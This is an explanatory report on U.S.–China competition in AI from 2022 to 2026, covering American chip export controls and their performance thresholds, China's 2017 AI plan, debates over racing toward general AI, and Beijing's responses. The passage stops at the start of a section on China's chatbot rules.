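# The U.S.–China rivalry in artificial intelligence, 2022–2026, and how each government has framed it

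## What the United States and China compete over in AI, and where policy stood in late 2022

The United States and China are the two leading countries in artificial intelligence (AI), and since late 2022 both governments have treated it as a matter of national power. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, while China has financed a domestic chip industry and pushed AI into factories and public services. By late November 2026 the two presidents had met three times in one year, with AI on the agenda.

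It is not entirely clear what the two countries are competing for. At various times officials have named the most capable model, military advantage, the size of the AI industry, the use of AI across the economy, and chip sales to the rest of the world. A country can lead in one of these and trail in another, so it matters which one a government means by winning.

### How developers make a frontier model

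Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These models can write, program, analyse images and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine the strength of the connections in a neural network. During training, software finds these numbers by repeatedly running examples through the network, measuring its errors and adjusting the weights to reduce them.

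The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, describes AI development in stages. Developers first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, engineers refine the model with sample answers, human ratings and problems whose solutions a computer can check. This takes less computing power but more labour. Finally, the company builds a product around the model and runs it for users. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

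Running a model also takes chips, because each answer requires new calculation. The newer "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer, need more calculation per answer. A country short of compute (the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that trains and runs AI models) may therefore struggle to train a frontier model, or may train one but be unable to serve it to hundreds of millions of people.

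A developer can build a good model more cheaply through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have built highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples from the teacher. The method needs only the teacher's answers, so it works even when the teacher's owner keeps the weights secret. Because someone has to build the teacher first, distillation helps a follower catch up but does not by itself advance the frontier.

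### Why advanced chips are the scarce input

Governments can control chips more easily than data or expertise. A handful of companies make chips, and a government can stop shipments at a border, while data is easy to copy and researchers can learn from published work or change jobs.

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the best-known AI chips but does not manufacture them. Emmie Hine's *AI's Great Power Paradox*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, puts Nvidia's share of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip it sells) at 92%. Its share of all AI chips is lower, since Google and Amazon design their own. The Taiwanese company TSMC does most of the manufacturing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs, estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's most advanced chip production. The finest patterns on such chips require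 extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML supplies. ASML's *Our products* describes the technology as "unique to ASML".

To become an AI chip, a processor also needs stacks of very fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging, in which TSMC sets the processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Conventional packaging cannot pack the connections densely enough, according to Epoch AI. Memory and packaging, rather than processor output, limited AI chip production in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's supply of both that year, but only about 12% of the output of advanced processors. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so these estimates are inferences from revenue and industry reports. A government that wants to hold back another country's AI can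 therefore target finished chips, factories, machines, memory or packaging.

Nearly all of these chokepoints lie in the United States or in places that work closely with it, which gives Washington unusual reach. But chipmakers also depend on China for rare earths. By Hine's figures, it mines roughly 70% of the world's supply and processes 90%.

Ownership of the finished chips is just as concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, whose data does not cover every owner. Much of this capacity is for rent, so a Chinese company that cannot import a chip may be able to use the same chip over the internet in, say, a Malaysian data centre. American rules came to target such remote access separately from chip exports.

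### Open and closed models, general AI and superintelligence

An AI company can keep a model closed and offer it only through an app or a programming interface. It can then watch for misuse, block a user or cut off a country. If it publishes the weights instead, anyone can download, run and adapt the model. Open-weight models greatly help researchers and poorer users, but the developer can never recall them, and others can remove their safeguards more easily. The difference matters a great deal for export policy because a government can restrict access to a closed model at any time, but not once the weights are public.

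Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Definitions vary, and the Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", which already exists. A Chinese official who calls for progress in it may mean human-level AI or just better versions of existing systems such as chatbots.

Superintelligence is now harder still to read. Researchers use the word for AI far beyond human ability. Since September 2026 the Trump administration has used it, or "SI", for AI of any kind, because Trump thinks that "artificial" suggests something fake. The White House announced that President Xi Jinping had agreed to the term, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. Chinese usage did not change much. After the two met again in November, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)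 had Xi warning about the risks of "AI", while in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, speaks of military decisions "that SI makes". When American officials regulate "super intelligence chips", as in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), they mean AI chips. (The bureau, BIS for short, is the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, the rules that require a government licence before listed goods or technology go to certain countries or users.)

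### China's plan of 2017

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by a group of linguists and China specialists, the document describes AI as "a new focus of international competition" and gives China until 2030 to become "the world's primary AI innovation center". It sets three steps, each with a target for the size of the industry:

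| By | Intended position | Core AI industry (RMB) | Related industries (RMB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the advanced level worldwide | over 150 billion | over 1 trillion |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | over 400 billion | over 5 trillion |
| 2030 | World-leading overall | over 1 trillion | over 10 trillion |

The 2030 target for related industries is ten times the target for AI itself. The State Council evidently expected most of the gain to come from the adoption of AI in factories, hospitals and cities, rather than from the sales of AI companies. None of the three steps has general AI as a goal.

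The planners acknowledged weaknesses, including a lack of major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Since 2014 the Chinese government had aimed to build a world-leading semiconductor industry in every part of the supply chain by 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress. The drive for self-reliance therefore predates the American controls, though the controls may have strengthened it.

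Other passages help explain why the plan alarmed people in Washington. The State Council wanted military and civilian research to benefit each other, and American officials have since cited this policy of military-civil fusion as a main reason for controls. It also wanted AI to help maintain "social stability", in part by detecting shifts in public mood early. The plan also calls for "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI and for laws, ethical norms and safety assessments by 2025, so regulation was part of the Chinese programme from the beginning.

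Chinese AI predates the plan. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) points out that China's technology giants had invested heavily well before the government set targets. The State Council gave companies the leading role in choosing technologies and reserved planning, support and regulation for government.

### The American commission of 2021

The fullest American account of the rivalry came in March 2021 from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body set up by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Its *Final Report* warned that America's technological predominance was under threat for the first time since the Second World War, and that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States in AI within a decade if trends did not change.

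In its 2021 final report, the U.S. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended making the armed forces ready for AI by 2025, raising federal spending on non-military AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026, creating a White House council under the vice president, and easing immigration for skilled people. On chips, it called for a commitment to stay "at least two generations ahead of China" by building new factories in the United States and coordinating export controls on chipmaking equipment with allies.

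The commission also proposed talks with competitors on how AI might destabilise a crisis, and wanted Russia and China to promise that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons. In the *South China Morning Post*, Jodi Xu Klein highlighted the report's view that the United States could compete without ending joint AI research or cutting off all technology trade.

From 2018 the first Trump administration tightened export controls, mostly company by company. BIS put Huawei and other Chinese firms on its Entity List, which requires a licence for exports to them. In 2020 it extended the controls to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei using American technology. The administration also persuaded the Dutch government to keep ASML's EUV machines out of China. Other trade still grew quickly, with American exports of chipmaking equipment to China rising from $1.4 billion in 2014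 to $6.8 billion in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service. In October 2022 BIS began to control whole classes of chips and chipmaking machines for all of China. ChatGPT was released the following month, so these controls came before the public excitement about chatbots.

### What a policy frame is

A policy frame describes a situation in a way that includes a view of the problem and so favours certain remedies. For example, people who agree on every fact about a chip can still disagree about whether Nvidia should sell it to a Chinese company. If the contest is to build the most capable model, selling a good chip, even one that is not Nvidia's best, gives a rival an input it lacks. If the contest is over whose technology the world uses, the sale keeps Chinese developers dependent on an American supplier. The Congressional Research Service reports that both arguments are made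 in Washington.

Race framing describes AI policy as a contest between the two countries that one of them will win. Hine finds it far more common in American official language than in Chinese, which tends to invoke international cooperation. That is fair for documents written for foreign readers, though the 2017 plan, which the State Council addressed to its own officials, is full of seizing the initiative. Four questions help to test such a description:

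1. What is the race for?
2. What would count as winning it?
3. Which instrument does the government use?
4. Who gains from describing the situation this way?

The two documents differ in their goals, measures of success and methods. The State Council wanted industrial strength and wide use of AI, set a date and a sum of money by which to judge success, and relied on state planning together with private companies. The American commission wanted to preserve a lead, a goal with no end point, and wrote that the AI race was unlike the race to the moon. Its methods were public spending, recruitment and export controls.

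Safra Catz of Oracle and Andrew Jassy of Amazon sat on the U.S. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which recommended a common digital infrastructure for the Pentagon and a national research infrastructure that included cloud computing. Both companies sell such services. In China, ministries and favoured firms also stood to gain from making AI a national priority. Such interests are a reason to check a claim against other evidence, but they do not show that it is false.

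### Timeline, October 2022 to November 2026

The dates of the American rules come from the Congressional Research Service, including its *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The dates of the 2026 summits come from The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

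- October 2022: BIS restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them.
- November 2022: The American company OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- October 2023: BIS extends the controls to chips that Nvidia had adapted for China; Beijing launches its Global AI Governance Initiative.
- May 2024: American and Chinese officials hold their first government talks on AI, in Geneva.
- November 2024: Presidents Biden and Xi affirm that human beings must control the use of nuclear weapons.
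- December 2024: BIS adds high-bandwidth memory to the controls and 140 Chinese entities to the Entity List.
- January 2025: The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips; the Chinese company DeepSeek releases its R1 model.
- May 2025: The Trump administration announces that it is rescinding the Diffusion Rule.
- July 2025: The United States publishes its AI Action Plan and China, days later, its Global AI Governance Action Plan.
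- August 2025: BIS approves sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China for a 15% share of the proceeds; the State Council issues its AI Plus policy.
- December 2025: Trump announces that Nvidia may sell China the stronger H200 chip.
- January 2026: BIS replaces its presumption of denial for the H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review.
- May 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Beijing.
- September 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Washington and agree to set up a channel for AI-related incidents.
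- November 2026: A BIS rule on remote access takes effect on the 19th, the day Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen.

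## The American chip controls of 2022–2025 and the aim of the largest possible lead

In September 2022 the Biden administration changed the aim of its export controls. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan told a technology conference that officials had until then used a "sliding scale" that required the United States to stay only a couple of generations ahead. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan, 2022). Eighteen months earlier, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had called for a lead of two generations.

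Under a sliding scale, the export limit rises as American technology improves, so American companies may sell an older product once they have a much better one. If the aim is the largest possible lead, the government doesn't have to raise the limit, and the gap between American technology and permitted exports widens each year the limit stays the same.

After the invasion of Ukraine, the United States and its allies cut off Russia's supply of chips. Sullivan concluded from this that export controls could be a "new strategic asset" for wearing down an adversary over time. The controls were one part of a strategy that also included $52 billion for the American chip industry, easier immigration for scientists and closer work with allies. His speech listed AI as one of several computing technologies, alongside microelectronics and quantum information, and did not mention general AI.

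### The rule of 7 October 2022

Three weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the doctrine into law with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule took effect in stages over two weeks, and BIS asked for public comments only afterwards. Companies complained about the speed. A year later, in its follow-up rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS argued that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile chipmaking machines.

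The 2022 BIS rule created a new category for high-performance chips and computers that contain them, and required a licence to send either to China. Officials review most applications under a "presumption of denial", which means they refuse a licence unless the applicant persuades them to grant it.

TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so controlling only shipments from the United States would have missed most of them. BIS therefore used the foreign direct product rule, which brings a chip made abroad under American law if it was made with certain American software or technology, or in a factory whose key machines derive from such technology. Almost all advanced chip factories depend on American technology of this kind. BIS applied a broader version of the rule to 28 Chinese organisations already on its Entity List, including the National University of Defense Technology and the AI companies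 SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek. It also required a licence for chips and many other parts bound for a Chinese supercomputer, defined as one capable of at least 100 petaflops (100 million billion high-precision calculations a second) within 41,600 cubic feet.

BIS also controlled some chipmaking machines directly, mainly tools that deposit thin layers of metal on a chip. A much broader rule required a licence to send anything under American jurisdiction, however ordinary, to a factory in China that the supplier knew made advanced chips. "Advanced" meant processors of the 16/14-nanometre generation or newer, working memory (DRAM) of 18 nanometres or less, and storage chips with at least 128 layers. BIS promised to review applications case by case for factories in China owned by companies from the United States or allied countries, so firms such as Samsung did not face automatic refusal.

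The most unusual part of the controls requires American citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence before they ship or service equipment for advanced chip production in China, or help someone else do so, even if the equipment has no American content. Older law already forbade Americans to support foreign weapons programmes knowingly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that China's policy of military-civil fusion made it too hard to know what a given chip was for, so it required a licence whether or not the person knew. Within days, ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. One commenter warned that some engineers would give up their American nationality. In its 2023 rule, BIS "highly discourages" this and warns such people not to assume that they could come back.

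BIS justified all the controls on military and human rights grounds. Its officials wrote that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, to speed up military decisions and to monitor its citizens. They cited China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 but did not argue that whoever built the most capable model would win anything. Sullivan's stated goal was much broader than the legal reasons BIS gave, and the Chinese government seized on the difference.

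### How BIS measures a chip

To control "advanced" chips, BIS needed a test that an exporter could apply to a product sheet. It settled on the speed at which a chip calculates and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips (interconnect speed).

BIS has since 2023 called its measure of calculation total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length)

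A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Neural networks consist mostly of these operations. By industry convention each one counts as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. A chip can typically do twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so multiplying by the bit length gives roughly the same score either way. In the agency's example, 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800. If a chip's score varies with bit length, the highest score counts.

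The 2022 rule required a licence for any chip that both scored 4,800 or more and had an interconnect speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second.

Nvidia's H100, its best AI chip at the time, was far over the limit. According to Nvidia, 256 of them together perform one exaflop, a billion billion operations a second, at 8 bits, or about 3,900 trillion each. But this figure is for "sparse" calculation, in which the chip skips zeros. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that this works only if at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. BIS counts dense calculation, with no skipping, which halves the figure to about 1,950 trillion. Multiplying that by eight, for the 8 bits, gives a TPP of about 15,600, more than three times the limit. The H100's interconnect, advertised at 900 gigabytes a second, also exceeded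 the limit on interconnect speed.

The older A100 only just fell under the controls. It performs 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, for a TPP of 4,992, and its interconnect runs at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. BIS evidently set both thresholds to catch it.

Because BIS controlled only chips that exceeded both limits, Nvidia had to lower only one of the two figures. Within a month it was selling the A800 in China. Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022) described this as the first reported effort by an American company to make an advanced chip for China that complied with the new rules. According to Lenovo Press, the A800 differs from the A100 only in its interconnect speed, which is 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. Nvidia then made the H800, a version of the H100 with a slower interconnect. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia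 creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800* relays a Reuters report that the speed was cut by about half, and names Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as users of the chip.

A slow interconnect delays training because developers split a large model across thousands of chips that must constantly exchange partial results, and chips sit idle while they wait for data. But engineers can work around this by arranging the training so that chips exchange data less often. The H800 kept its full calculating power for AI purposes, and DeepSeek later used H800s to train its V3 and R1 models.

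### October 2023: performance density and the H20

BIS wrote in its 2023 rule that chips below the 2022 limits could offer "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models, so it dropped the interconnect test. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough by itself to bring a chip under the controls, which ended sales of the A800 and H800 to China. TechPowerUp listed both among the chips that the new rule covered, along with the A100, the H100 and Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 4090.

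With only a TPP limit, a designer could cut a powerful chip into several weaker ones and sell them together. BIS blocked this with performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres (counting only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors). Suppose that a company slices a chip with a TPP of 6,000 into three pieces of 2,000. Each piece is well below 4,800, but the density of each is the same as before, so a density limit still catches them. For data-centre chips the limits became:

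| TPP | Performance density | To send the chip to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | licence, presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | licence, presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | notify BIS, which has 25 days to object |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | notify BIS, which has 25 days to object |

Nvidia again designed a chip to stay within the limits. The H20 belongs to the same family as the H100 but performs only 296 trillion operations a second at 8 bits. This gives it a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the third row of the table begins. Its silicon is as large as the H100's, about 814 square millimetres, so its density is only 2.9, which keeps it out of the second and fourth rows as well.

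| Chip | TPP | Interconnect (GB/s) | Density | Under the 2022 rule | Under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | controlled | controlled |
| H100 | about 15,600 | 900 | about 19 | controlled | controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | free | controlled |
| H800 | about 15,600 | about half the H100's | about 19 | free | controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | free | free |

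With the interconnect test gone, Nvidia could give the H20 the full interconnect speed of 900 gigabytes a second. BIS set no limit on memory speed, so Nvidia also gave the chip faster memory than the H100 has. According to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from IFP, a Washington think tank that favours controls, memory speed is usually what limits a chip that is answering users' questions. The H20 was therefore weak for training models but rather good for running them. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had said in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around the limits to enable Chinese AI, she would control it the very next day, but the H20 stayed on sale in China for the rest of Biden's term.

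The fixed limits had the effect Sullivan wanted. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, a ceiling fixed for three years falls behind new chips by a factor of about four. They put the gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips at 23.6 times before the Trump administration's rule change of January 2026, which cut it to 3.54 times.

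Chinese companies had bought chips through foreign subsidiaries, so the 2023 revision also required a licence for sales to any buyer whose headquarters or parent company was in China, wherever the buyer was. To make smuggling through third countries harder, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, though it promised to approve most sales to those not under an American arms embargo. Its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* also announced exemptions for consumer chips, new warning signs for factories that receive suspicious designs, and the addition of two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries to the Entity List.

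BIS also added more chipmaking machines to its control list. Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023), a law firm's summary, notes that the agency considered the added tools useful, with few exceptions, only for making logic chips of 16/14 nanometres or less. The original controls were fragile because the United States had imposed them alone, and Dutch and Japanese firms sell competing machines. By the time of the expansion, Japan and the Netherlands had adopted their own restrictions.

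The reasons officials gave for the controls also changed. In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, they wrote mostly about weapons design, supercomputers and surveillance. In 2023 they named "frontier AI models" as the concern and listed what such models might do in war, from recognising targets to cyber attacks. BIS also asked for advice on Chinese companies that rent computing power in foreign data centres, but it left that gap open.

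### December 2024 and the Diffusion Rule

In December 2024 BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei were buying from abroad. The rules covered any stack that moves more than two gigabytes a second per square millimetre, which included every type then in production. They exempted memory already packaged with a permitted processor, so the H20 could still go to China with its memory attached, but Huawei could no longer buy the same memory for its own chips. BIS also added controls on 24 kinds of chipmaking machine and three kinds of software, and put 140 more entities on the Entity List. It extended the controls to more foreign-made equipment, but not to machines from Japan or the Netherlands.

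Until January 2025, BIS had tried to keep chips away from China and from places that might pass them on. The AI Diffusion Rule, issued that month in the last week of Biden's term, sorted countries into three tiers and proposed to decide how much computing power nearly every country could have.

The top tier was the United States and 18 close partners, among them Britain, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, Germany and France, where buyers could import chips more or less freely. The bottom tier was China, Russia and the other countries under an American arms embargo, which still faced a presumption of denial. The middle tier was every other country, including India, Israel, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia and 17 members of the European Union. Each middle-tier country could import chips with a combined TPP of up to 790 million through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s and perhaps enough for one large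 training cluster. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year needed no licence and did not count towards the cap, and a government that signed an agreement with Washington on security could double its cap.

Large American cloud companies could apply for general permission to build abroad, but they had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. BIS also controlled model weights for the first time. Exporting the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations would need a licence, while open-weight models were exempt.

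The rule's logic follows from Sullivan's doctrine. If computing power determines who leads in AI, and Chinese companies can rent it in Malaysia or buy it through Dubai, then a government that wants the largest possible lead has to concern itself with those places too. The drawback was that Washington treated friendly countries as possible routes for China to get computing power. Poland protested at being in a lower tier than Germany, and Nvidia argued that buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, days before companies had to comply.

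### Why a short lead might become a lasting one

The official reasons for the controls were military, and they do not depend on general AI. But by 2024 a more ambitious argument had become influential in Washington and in the AI companies, namely that the first country to build general AI might gain an advantage that nobody could ever reverse. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this the "dominance doctrine". (One of them, Andrea Miotti, runs a group that campaigns against superintelligence, so they are not sympathisers.) In their account it has three steps:

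1. AI systems learn to do most of the work of AI research. Progress then no longer depends on the number of human experts, and speeds up sharply.
2. The leader uses the resulting systems to invent and mass-produce weapons, such as drone swarms, better missile defence and cyber attacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate.
3. With this superiority the leader can stop all rival AI programmes, by threat or by force, at little cost to itself.

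The argument depends on its third step more than it seems to. If two countries have equal resources and one is six months behind, the follower still reaches each level six months after the leader, however fast progress becomes. But the faster AI improves, the more those six months matter. With slow improvement, the follower has a slightly worse model, while with explosive improvement the gap might be between a human-level system and one far beyond it. The lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses its advantage during those six months, or if it has more of some input that the follower cannot get, which is what chip controls try to secure.

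Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest public case for seeking the largest possible lead in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay of June 2024. He called general AI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expected automated research to compress a decade of progress into a year or less. In that case, he wrote, "a lead of mere months could be decisive", even against a country with nuclear weapons. He wanted AI companies to guard their secrets far better and expected the government to take over the development of general AI. Once the United States was clearly going to win, he argued, it could offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs in return for accepting limits on the technology. He had also just founded an investment firm that bets on general AI.

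In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, proposed a similar plan, which he called an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its own chip supply, scale up quickly and delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking machines. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and offer the benefits of AI to a growing number of countries in exchange for their support. Isolated adversaries would eventually find it better to accept the same bargain. Amodei hoped that democracies could turn their superiority in AI into "a durable advantage". His plan relied on a coalition of allies rather than an American project like Aschenbrenner's, but both plans require export controls.

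The Biden administration never went quite so far. Its National Security Memorandum on AI, also of October 2024, declared that the United States must lead the world in developing safe and trustworthy AI. It ordered the intelligence agencies to treat foreign spying on American AI companies as a priority and told departments to make it easier to build data centres. Much of the document, however, is about getting the military and intelligence agencies to use AI that already exists. Biden's officials warned of losing ground to competitors if the government was slow, a worry about adoption as much as about who builds the strongest model. Sullivan has since described his approach on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution as "compete like hell" while managing the competition so that it did not turn into conflict. He thinks this approach can work even with very powerful AI.

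In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took a less cautious position. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire general AI, with long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The commission defined general AI as systems that match or exceed humans in every cognitive field and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what researchers call superintelligence. A race to general AI requires a rival with the same goal, which China's 2017 plan had not set.

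### Objections to racing

In March 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued against the Manhattan Project idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They did so even though Schmidt had chaired the 2021 commission that warned Americans they might lose their lead, and even though all three accept the premise of the dominance doctrine, comparing a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

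Hendrycks and his colleagues argue that a large American AI project could not stay secret, since its data centres and power plants would be visible from space. China would expect either to face an unbeatable opponent or to suffer if the Americans lost control of what they built. It would therefore have strong reasons to sabotage the project, first by spying and covert cyber attacks and, if those failed, by striking the data centres. The United States would do the same to a Chinese project. Hendrycks and his colleagues call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They recommend that governments rely on it, keep chips away from terrorists and rogue states, and compete in ordinary ways, such as making more chips at home.

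Their argument depends on each government being able to see how close its rival is and to set it back, and neither ability is certain. Data centres are easy to photograph, but software breakthroughs are not, and a developer can spread the work over many sites. Sabotage might also delay a project by only weeks. Still, the argument seriously weakens the case for an openly declared race, which assumes that the losing side will not try to stop the winner.

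Other critics doubt that a first-mover advantage would last. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, and Soviet spies helped to end it. AI may be easier to copy than a bomb, since followers can read published research, hire people, steal weights or train on a stronger model's answers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, points out that the strong version of the argument rests on several assumptions, including that AI will speed up AI research and that the leader can maintain its lead indefinitely. Amadori and colleagues quote him as finding it plausible that AI might at some point reach such a phase. Many economists and AI researchers expect slower progress, limited by experiments, energy and factories. In that case, a six-month lead would matter about as much as it does in any other industry.

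Building superintelligence first does not benefit a government that cannot control it. Everyone in the dominance camp assumes that the operators will stay in charge, and Amadori and colleagues identify this assumption as what separates the camp from those who expect human extinction. Amodei and Aschenbrenner take the danger seriously and argue that a large lead gives the leader time to slow down and make its systems safe. That is perhaps the best argument for the largest possible lead, but it only works if the leader does slow down and the rival does not speed up in response to the controls.

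### Beijing's response

Chinese officials never accepted that the controls were about weapons. The day after the October 2022 rule, the foreign ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its technological dominance, and in December China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization. In November 2023 Xi told Biden that such measures deprived the Chinese people of their right to development. Sullivan had answered such criticism in April 2023 by calling the controls "tailored" and denying that they were a blockade. His speech of the previous September makes this description harder to believe, although most trade in ordinary chips did continue.

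China retaliated slowly at first and faster later. In May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying the products of Micron, an American memory maker. That summer it began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two chipmaking metals of which it is the main producer. In December 2024 it responded to the new American rule within a day by banning sales of both metals to the United States. A week later it opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia.

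The more important response was state funding. In May 2024 the Chinese government set up the third round of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, more than the two earlier rounds combined. State-backed buyers also came under pressure to choose Chinese chips. Beijing had wanted self-reliance since 2014, so much of this would have happened anyway. But the controls changed the attitude of private companies, which had much preferred Nvidia's products and now had a reason to help Huawei improve its own.

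### Whether the controls slowed China

The evidence is clearest on the number of chips. IFP estimates that China's output of AI chips reached only 1–4% of American production in 2025 and would fall to 1–2% in 2026. It attributes this to shortages of advanced processors and high-bandwidth memory, both of which BIS targeted. Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with better memory, had about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory speed than Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, and Huawei had no plans to match it before the end of 2027. IFP calculated that if China received no American chips, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026. IFP wanted to keep the controls, and its projections depend on how much chips from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, improve. But even if the projections are off by a factor of five, the gap is large.

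In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor that SMIC had made without EUV machines, which many people in Washington had thought impractical at scale. Chinese factories also stocked up on equipment while they could, and China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024. Smugglers brought in chips as well. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. As of late 2025, according to IFP, Chinese developers still trained their models overwhelmingly on American chips. The controls had made computing power scarce and expensive in China, but Huawei's chips had not yet become the standard choice.

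The effect on Chinese research is harder to establish. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) studied whether Chinese developers turned to open models when Washington tightened its rules. They counted "forks" of projects related to language models, which are copies that programmers make of public code to work on it themselves. Around major American policy announcements, Chinese-linked projects gained an average of 0.143 extra forks a week, against 0.012 for American ones. The difference was largest around the export controls. After 2022, Chinese researchers also put relatively more effort into methods that save computing power, such as compressing models and running them on small devices.

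The findings make sense, since engineers who are short of chips will look for ways to need fewer. But 0.143 forks a week is one extra copy per project every seven weeks, which is a small change to base a national strategy on. The October 2022 rule also came less than two months before ChatGPT, after which interest in language models grew rapidly worldwide. Chinese developers had a further reason to prefer models they could download, since OpenAI did not offer its services in China. Jin and colleagues describe their result as an association. Their study is decent evidence that Chinese developers adapted to the controls, but much weaker evidence that the controls left them better off than unlimited access to chips would have.

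## Safety rules and the first government talks, 2023–2024

While BIS was tightening its chip rules, Beijing and Washington were writing their first rules for large AI models, and for a time both described AI as a shared danger. Between the release of ChatGPT and the end of Biden's term, they signed an international declaration on AI risks, backed each other's resolutions at the United Nations and agreed that people should control the use of nuclear weapons. Their officials held formal talks on AI once, in Geneva, and achieved almost nothing. The chip controls were part of the reason, but the two governments also meant rather different things by safety.

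### China's rules for public chatbots

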